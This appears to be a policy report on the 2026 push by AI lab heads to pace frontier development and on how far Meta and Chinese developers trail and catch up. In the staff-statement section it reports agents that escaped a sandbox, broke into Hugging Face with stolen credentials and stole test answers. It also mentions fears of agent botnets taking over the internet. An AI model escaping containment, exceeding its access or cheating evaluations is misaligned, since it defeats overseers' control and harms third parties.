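# Capable AI developers outside the Anglo-American founder network

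## The laboratory heads who agreed to slow down, and the developers who did not

Four of the world's largest AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, the best-known figures at their companies, said publicly on 12 September 2026 that AI development should slow down.

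Other companies can build advanced models, and they made no such declaration. One is Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects a coordinated slowdown. Several more are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. If these developers carry on while the others hold back, the slowdown may allow more time to make AI safer, or it may only change who is ahead.

The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which developers need to train models, run experiments and serve users. A developer releases open weights when it publishes a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model.

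Pacing means continuing to improve models, but more slowly than one could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that set off the September declarations, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it. Altman said in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that progress will stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has real costs. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin attributed the preference for slowing down over stopping to fatalism in the industry, where people think that somebody will build the technology sooner or later. They therefore regard an indefinite pause as impractical and hope to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up.

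### Friends, rivals and former colleagues

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Musk was an early investor, and Google bought the company in 2014. During a later legal battle with Altman, Musk recalled having "many dinners" in 2015 with people who wanted to talk about AI safety, including Altman (techyes, *Here we are in 2026 and AI is scary smart*, 2026, apparently a copy of a news live blog). OpenAI was founded that December with Musk and Altman as its first co-chairs, and Musk said Google's strength in AI was one of his worries. Amodei joined in 2016. In 2021 he and several colleagues left to form Anthropic, which has presented itself as the more safety-minded company. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023, and then took OpenAI and Altman to court.

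These four men form a founder network because they share a history, know one another personally, and have all said that AI could end in catastrophe. But their history is largely one of people falling out, and their shared fear has so far led to more competitors than agreements. By the founders' own accounts, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began at least partly because somebody worried about AI stopped trusting whoever was building it at the time.

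The ties also extend below the heads of the laboratories. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI as well. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, spent some months at Anthropic and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer company. Former colleagues can call each other, and they know which of a rival's safety claims to take seriously.

A restraint network is a small group whose members refrain from something dangerous because they know and trust, or can watch, one another. Martin describes the laboratories as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither of two rivals wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. This is a milder problem than the textbook prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so assurance changes nothing. If the laboratory heads would all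 rather slow down together than win a race that might end in disaster, they lack only assurance, and personal trust can supply some of it. That depends on whether they sincerely fear disaster and whether the fear outweighs the money.

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace asked why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei found it so hard to coordinate on slowing down. All four said that AI posed a huge and imminent risk, yet all were apparently giving in to an arms race. Grace asked whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if they talked it over and agreed to one. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them belonged to a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. She doubted that they were trying their hardest to solve the problem.

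It is a good question, and it shows how often people use "arms race" as an excuse. Her answer about everyone outside the four is less convincing. She assumes that the four could win over anyone else they needed, and she asks whether the trouble with China's leader is that none of them has his phone number. She does not mention Zuckerberg in the post.

By then two of the four, Hassabis and Amodei, had already said they would prefer a slower pace, speaking at Davos in January, as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported. At the same meeting Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He sees the Chinese government as a danger as well as AI itself, which makes his view of the risk an awkward basis for an understanding with Chinese developers.

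In July the founder network came closer to a common position on regulation. Hassabis published a plan for an industry-funded testing body that government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compared this with what the others wanted. Amodei favoured a federal agency, modelled on the American aviation regulator, with the power to block a release. Altman preferred an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would use access to models and markets as leverage. Altman still called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", and Musk, then openly at odds with Altman, called it "a good starting point". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing.

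### The staff statement of July 2026

A security breach made this general sympathy more urgent. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from a closed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, found an unknown software flaw that let them onto the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were sitting. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own laboratory. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the episode forced OpenAI to pause training and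 was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for pacing the whole frontier did not yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

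The signatories' request was modest and did not call on any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The statement also had support from management. Amodei signed it, OpenAI helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

The signatories came from well beyond the founder network. They included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta; and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) also listed employees of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication. Of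 these, 267 were anonymous, so nearly a quarter were unwilling to put their names publicly to even this mild request. The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

Zuckerberg disagreed within a day, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). He and his chief scientist were now publicly on different sides.

Over the following weeks Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training, and some people in the industry saw the statement as the direct cause. Fortune described the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow so much that they lost customers to a more capable rival. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,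 echoed the warning.

### 12 September and the three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little value in a pause in 2023 because, he explained, the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas they could learn a lot from current models. He thought that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

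*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk quoted it an hour later with the words "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and in an interview released the same day he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, though "the details need working through".

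Musk's reply was surprising because, as Berkowitz notes, he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he did sign the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, that Hassabis would no longer be chief executive. He now chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, so he has less direct control over a training schedule to back his endorsement than Altman or Amodei.

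The laboratory heads had feuded for years, but they publicly agreed on the direction, slowing down, in nine hours. This was quick, and it answers part of Grace's question. However, they signed no common text, and the three replies contained no figure for how much to slow down and no date by which anyone would start, so nearly all of the bargaining was still to be done.

Sceptics criticised this gap. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves at once without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and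 preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should police itself. Both objections have some weight. A leader who proposes that everyone slow down is also proposing to stay in the lead. This does not make the danger unreal, but a rival might be more suspicious of the proposal than a friend would be.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

The plan would have each frontier company embed a team of outside evaluators with lasting, employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, and cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting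 for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the plan depends on this step, because promises to slow down mean little if rivals cannot check them.

Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei also limited any such slowdown to the length of the American lead over China.

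Under global coordination, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible option. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent.

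In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposed: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The move towards law makes sense because goodwill among four men can start a slowdown but does not bind a company whose head disagrees with them.

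### Three ways of being outside

A participant is a developer that has agreed to a given act of restraint. An outside developer is one that could build advanced models but has not agreed. Outside developers have different reasons for not agreeing, and what might lead them to agree depends on those reasons.

Some of the developers who did not agree to slow down have never worked with the laboratory heads and have no reason to trust them. A late-night message from Hassabis would come from a stranger. Meetings, staff exchanges and time could build that trust. Other developers know the laboratory heads and have heard the argument about risk, but they do not believe it, or do not believe that a joint slowdown is the answer. More contact will not help much with them, which leaves new evidence, pressure from their own staff, or compulsion. A third group answers to a different government. A company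 in another jurisdiction might share the fear and like the people, but still be beyond the reach of American law and subject to a state with its own plans.

The table places eight developers on these three measures.

| Developer | Personal ties to the founder network | View of a slowdown, July to September 2026 | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes; its chief scientist came from OpenAI | Chief executive opposed; chief scientist signed the July statement | United States |
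| Amazon | Yes; a large investor in Anthropic | Company's view unclear; some staff signed | United States |
| Mistral | Some; its chief executive used to work at DeepMind | Company's view unclear; some staff signed | France |
| Zhipu | Slight; joined the same safety pledge in 2024 | No known call to slow | China |
| DeepSeek | None evident | No known call to slow | China |
| Moonshot | None evident | No known call to slow | China |
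| Alibaba | None evident | No known call to slow | China |
| Huawei | None evident | No known call to slow | China |

The Chinese rows are the least certain. "None evident" means that no tie is publicly apparent, but researchers may still know one another from conferences or from studying together. Laboratories that have said nothing about a slowdown may also take the risk seriously. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one in China was having the same kind of moment, but that describes a general mood and is weak evidence of what the head of Moonshot privately believes. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, Zhipu signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and xAI, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within set limits. The Chinese laboratories may be outside on all three counts, but only the difference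 of jurisdiction is beyond doubt.

Mistral falls in between. French and European law governs it, so Washington cannot simply give it orders, but France is a democracy and Amodei's second step would cover it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, posed for the group photograph at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park with Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, the head of Amazon's cloud business and a senior Meta executive. The photograph proves little about friendship, but it does show that these companies were already attending the same safety talks.

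Meta has the ties and falls under the same law as OpenAI and Anthropic. It stays out of the slowdown only from conviction, and judging by the July signatures, Zuckerberg holds that conviction more than his scientists do. An American statute could therefore bind Meta whatever Zuckerberg thinks, and Meta would slow down without a statute if he changed his mind. Neither would be enough for DeepSeek or Moonshot. Even a founder there who came to share Amodei's fears and trusted him completely would need Beijing to allow a slowdown, and would want to know that the Americans were keeping to theirs.

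## How far behind the outside developers are, and how they catch up

At the start of December 2026, Moonshot's best model was about three months behind Anthropic's by one broad measure of ability. By other measures, the best outside models were two to ten months behind. If the leaders slow down, how outside developers make progress will matter as much as how far behind they are. Those that mainly copy the leaders will slow down too, while those that rely on their own research will use the time to catch up.

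### Measuring the distance

A lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. The usual way to calculate it is to give both developers' models the same tests and find when a leading model first scored as high as the outside model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The index puts models from different periods on a single scale. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 at the beginning of September, so Kimi's lag was 93 days. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 177 days earlier, which put Amazon about six months behind Anthropic and three behind Moonshot.

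These numbers depend on the end date used, because a lag grows daily until the outside developer releases something better. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. But Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot had already unveiled the model on 23 October, and counting to that date gives only 52 days. The 52-day figure is the better measure of how quickly Moonshot can match an American model, while the 93-day figure measures how old the abilities are in the best model that anyone can download today.

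Several other groups make the same calculation with different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a general index, and Barry used a version of it for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish about half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Governments also run tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, follows cybersecurity in particular, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

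| Source and month (2026) | Outside model | Subject of the tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
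| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | About 4 months at launch |

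These figures, all for open-weight models, are a fair guide to the Chinese laboratories, which publish the weights of their best models, but they leave out Meta, whose newest models are closed. In November Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Meta is probably much closer to the front than those scores suggest, because they compare Anthropic's best model with Meta's second-best. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the stronger Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in October on an earlier version of the index, when the leader had 58. Muse Wonder Full also came first on one of the new version's tests of knowledge work.

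### Why the figures disagree

Two seemingly honest estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models differ by about six months. DeepSeek's own test results put it level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each benchmark task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

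P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Those 460 points are worth about fourteen times the odds. On a task where DeepSeek's model would succeed half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

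The disagreement with DeepSeek comes from the choice of tests. On three public sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, they scored 46% and 79%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but its figure deserves more trust than results a developer selects, because CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

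*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were further behind on private benchmarks, by eight to ten months compared with four to six on public ones. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or hidden answers. This widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12, though no model had changed. Some of the increase may be because the new tests cover harder subjects.

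One explanation is that developers train their models for the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes this as normal across the industry and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. It adds that Z.ai probably cares somewhat more about its scores than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because its share price responds to public rankings. Training this way still teaches a model something, but its score overstates what it can do on unfamiliar work.

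But an outside developer can do well on a private test too. AA-Briefcase is a wholly private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar office work from thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second on it in July with 1,543 points, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of every OpenAI model. Nobody could have trained on the questions, so the model was good at that kind of work, though it was slow, taking nearly an hour per task.

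Outside models are often much stronger in some subjects than in others. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on one coding test, the highest of any model. It scored 34% on a test of scientific work, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and 37% on a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. A single estimate of Moonshot's lag in months combines subjects where it leads with others where it is far behind, so the estimate is a poor guide to any particular danger.

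*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American institutes ran together in July. In each of 41 tasks, a model had to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The most capable American models reached the highest level of success, where the attacker can run any code on the target, in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 reached it in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

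That weakness shrank quickly. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the gap in months had stayed roughly the same since July, while freely available models had become more capable.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 again shows the difference between a developer's numbers and an outsider's. In August Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index gave it 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The resulting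 lag of six to seven months is measured to October, so about two months of it came after Z.ai announced the model.

### The models that nobody outside has tested

All these calculations compare released models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Laboratories do have unreleased models, such as the OpenAI research system involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

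Interconnects considers faster release the largest single reason the Chinese laboratories appear to keep up. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to spend months on testing, and the Chinese companies use those months to improve their own models. If that is right, the Chinese laboratories are further behind than the released models suggest, perhaps by several months. These release times are the newsletter's informed guess, and only the companies know the true dates.

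This also makes the lag a poor measure of a slowdown. Suppose Anthropic kept training at full speed but held each model back for three more months of safety checks. The measured gap would shrink by three months, but Moonshot would be no closer to matching Anthropic's unreleased models. If Anthropic slowed its training instead, the published figures might look the same, but Moonshot would actually be catching up.

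The trend in the lag is also hard to determine. The lags at release in Raschka's chart include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open models could finish was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up within a year, but growth rates fitted to a handful of models seldom last, and AISI's December result shows no further narrowing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scores each generation of models on the benchmarks of its day, because a test that separates the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. On that basis, DeepSeek V3 caught up with GPT-4o in December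 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

The best outside models have been about two to six months behind on public tests for over two years, and often six months or more behind on unfamiliar ones. The gap between the laboratories themselves is larger than these tests show, by an unknown amount.

### The outsiders' own research

Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone. In post-training, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and trains it for particular kinds of work. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated workplaces, called environments, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Z.ai used more environments, more varied tasks and more compute than before. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters and outscored the much larger Kimi K3 on many benchmarks. Interconnects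 argues that developers can't get environments, or the machinery for running them at scale, by copying another model's answers.

Moonshot similarly made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which came out in July, according to Franzen. Two of the biggest Chinese advances of the second half of 2026 thus came from more work on models the companies already owned, and a slowdown in California would not have interrupted that work.

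These companies also have years of experience. Researchers at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021 and a large one in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. The skill is also spread across several firms. In November 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model. DeepSeek had the lead by April 2026, Z.ai probably had the best open-weight model in June, and Moonshot led again in October. If one of them ran into trouble or agreed to hold back, another would be close behind.

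Even so, some of what looks like independent research depends on American spending. Interconnects reports, with great uncertainty about the scale, that American data companies sell training environments to Chinese laboratories, possibly the same ones that the leading American laboratories use. The Chinese buyer then releases the resulting model sooner. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) discusses whether American firms should be selling at all. A slowdown could either shrink or expand this trade. The leading American laboratories' orders pay for the design of new environments, so fewer orders would leave less to resell, but a supplier that loses business from Anthropic has more reason to sell to Chinese laboratories.

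Releasing models faster might give the outside developers a further advantage. Interconnects suggests that if models come to improve through contact with users, whoever releases first will collect the data first. A second Interconnects essay, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), expects user feedback to help closed laboratories pull ahead in at least one technical area, because they can train on it directly. Both could be true, and a company that limits the pace of its training while continuing to serve customers would still benefit from their feedback.

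### Published work and people who move

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The leading American companies now disclose far less about how they build their models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish technical reports along with their model weights, and other developers study both. If the leaders slowed down, other developers would lose little of this published work, because so much of it comes from companies that would not be slowing down.

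Whenever the leaders release a model, they still show other developers that something works. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and showed that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before it answered. The company hid the full reasoning and gave few details of the training. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later and publicly explained how it had trained it. DeepSeek's researchers had to work out a method, but they knew one existed. Without a leader ahead of them, outside developers would have to use more of their limited compute on ideas that fail.

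Employees hired from a rival bring more than proof that a result is possible. Meta recruited heavily from its rivals in 2025, and that December the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Such hiring looks less important for the leading Chinese laboratories, since Interconnects attributes Z.ai's success largely to the supply of talented graduates from Tsinghua. Outsiders have almost no way to measure how much any one employee passes on.

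A slowdown might well increase this movement of researchers. Those who dislike the new pace can leave for a company that has not adopted it, and their knowledge stays useful for longer when the frontier moves slowly.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

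In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had reached the model through services that resell access. That month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to extract the abilities of American models, and that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

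DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of this charge. During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in their training data would have included some AI-written text. That denial covers only R1 and does not address what Anthropic later said about Claude.

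In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation, though they had not yet agreed on a pace for AI development. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that a network of accounts caught at one company is easier to spot at the others.

Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which nobody else has been able to inspect. They count the questions asked but don't measure how much anyone learned from the answers. The evidence is also much weaker against DeepSeek than against MiniMax. DeepSeek asked under 1% of the questions, which might be enough to copy a particular skill or help grade another model's work but could hardly account for a whole frontier model.

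Interconnects takes distillation seriously but does not regard it as the main reason the Chinese laboratories keep up. It cites recent research showing simple ways to extract reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer, which American companies try to conceal. It says Chinese laboratories could certainly use such methods at scale, and asks why the American companies have sought the government's help instead of blocking these methods themselves.

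The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a little evidence on the other side, suggesting that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on cyberattacks in July. This is plausible because American companies block requests for help with attacks, so a model that learned from their answers would have seen few good examples. But a laboratory that had not yet worked much on cybersecurity would show the same weakness, and Moonshot's rapid improvement by October suggests that it could catch up when it tried.

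This channel depends more directly on the leaders than any other, because developers can only copy models that the leaders have built and released. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so the copiers evidently want the newest material. Slower releases would give them less of it, though they could keep learning from the models already on sale.

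### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would give a developer all of the model's ability, whereas copying its answers gives only part. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that through distillation, theft of weights and copied research secrets, China could close much or all of the American lead overnight. Citing a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, he argues that the laboratories are not on course to withstand a determined state and would probably need help to do so.

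There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading American model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful theft might never become public. Knowledge behind such models has been stolen, however. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while dealing with Chinese firms.

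Parrack counts this as a reason to slow down, because slowing would give the laboratories time to improve their security. He is right if they use the time for that. Otherwise, slowing makes theft more worthwhile, since a stolen model stays near the frontier for longer.

### Chips, bought or rented

However much an outside developer copies from others, it still needs compute. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which Lambert calls the "remote access loophole". How much they rent is unclear.

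Chips alone are not enough for a developer to catch up. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but its Ergo model was about three months behind one from Moonshot, which has far less hardware. Meta has also spent heavily without taking the lead.

A slowdown would not reduce this supply. If the leaders trained less and ordered fewer chips, other American buyers could get them more easily. If the leaders instead used the spare capacity to serve customers, as Parrack expects from pacing, the chip market would barely change.

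### How much of their progress depends on the leaders

The size of the gap between the outside developers and the leaders is known to within a few months. The value of a slowdown depends on how much of the outsiders' progress comes from the leaders, and little is known about that.

The stable gap gives some reason to think that the outside developers depend heavily on the leaders. If every company worked alone, those with a small fraction of the leaders' compute should fall steadily further behind. That has not happened in the published scores since 2024, so something useful must be passing from the leaders to the rest. Interconnects describes it as odd that the American companies have such a large lead in resources and cannot pull away.

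But its explanation, that the Americans wait months to release their models, would account for the same pattern without any copying. The leaders' unreleased models could be getting further ahead while the gap between products stays the same. Greater efficiency is another possible explanation, and the newsletter thinks Z.ai gets much more out of its chips than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

In autumn 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is what one would expect if Moonshot did not depend much on the leaders, but it is only a rough test. It covers two releases by one company, the pauses were partial, and a model that takes months to train reflects decisions made well before the pauses. A longer slowdown would be a much better test, because one could see whether the outsiders' scores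 flattened as they approached those of the best released American model.

Outside developers could close most of the present gap even if they only copy the leaders. The leaders have already released models several months ahead of anything from Moonshot or DeepSeek, and those models will remain available to query during a slowdown. Dependence on copying would start to matter once the outside developers caught up, because an imitator would then have nobody left to copy, while a laboratory with strong research of its own could take the lead.

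## How much delay a slowdown can buy

Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development to work on safety, but by no more than the length of the American lead, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could otherwise pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls this limit "the China clause".

Amodei had sounded much gloomier in January, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

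This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Amodei's January essay already proposed denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, which would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. By September he thought it was time to start using that buffer. He has not gone further since, and in November he still called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not get there first.

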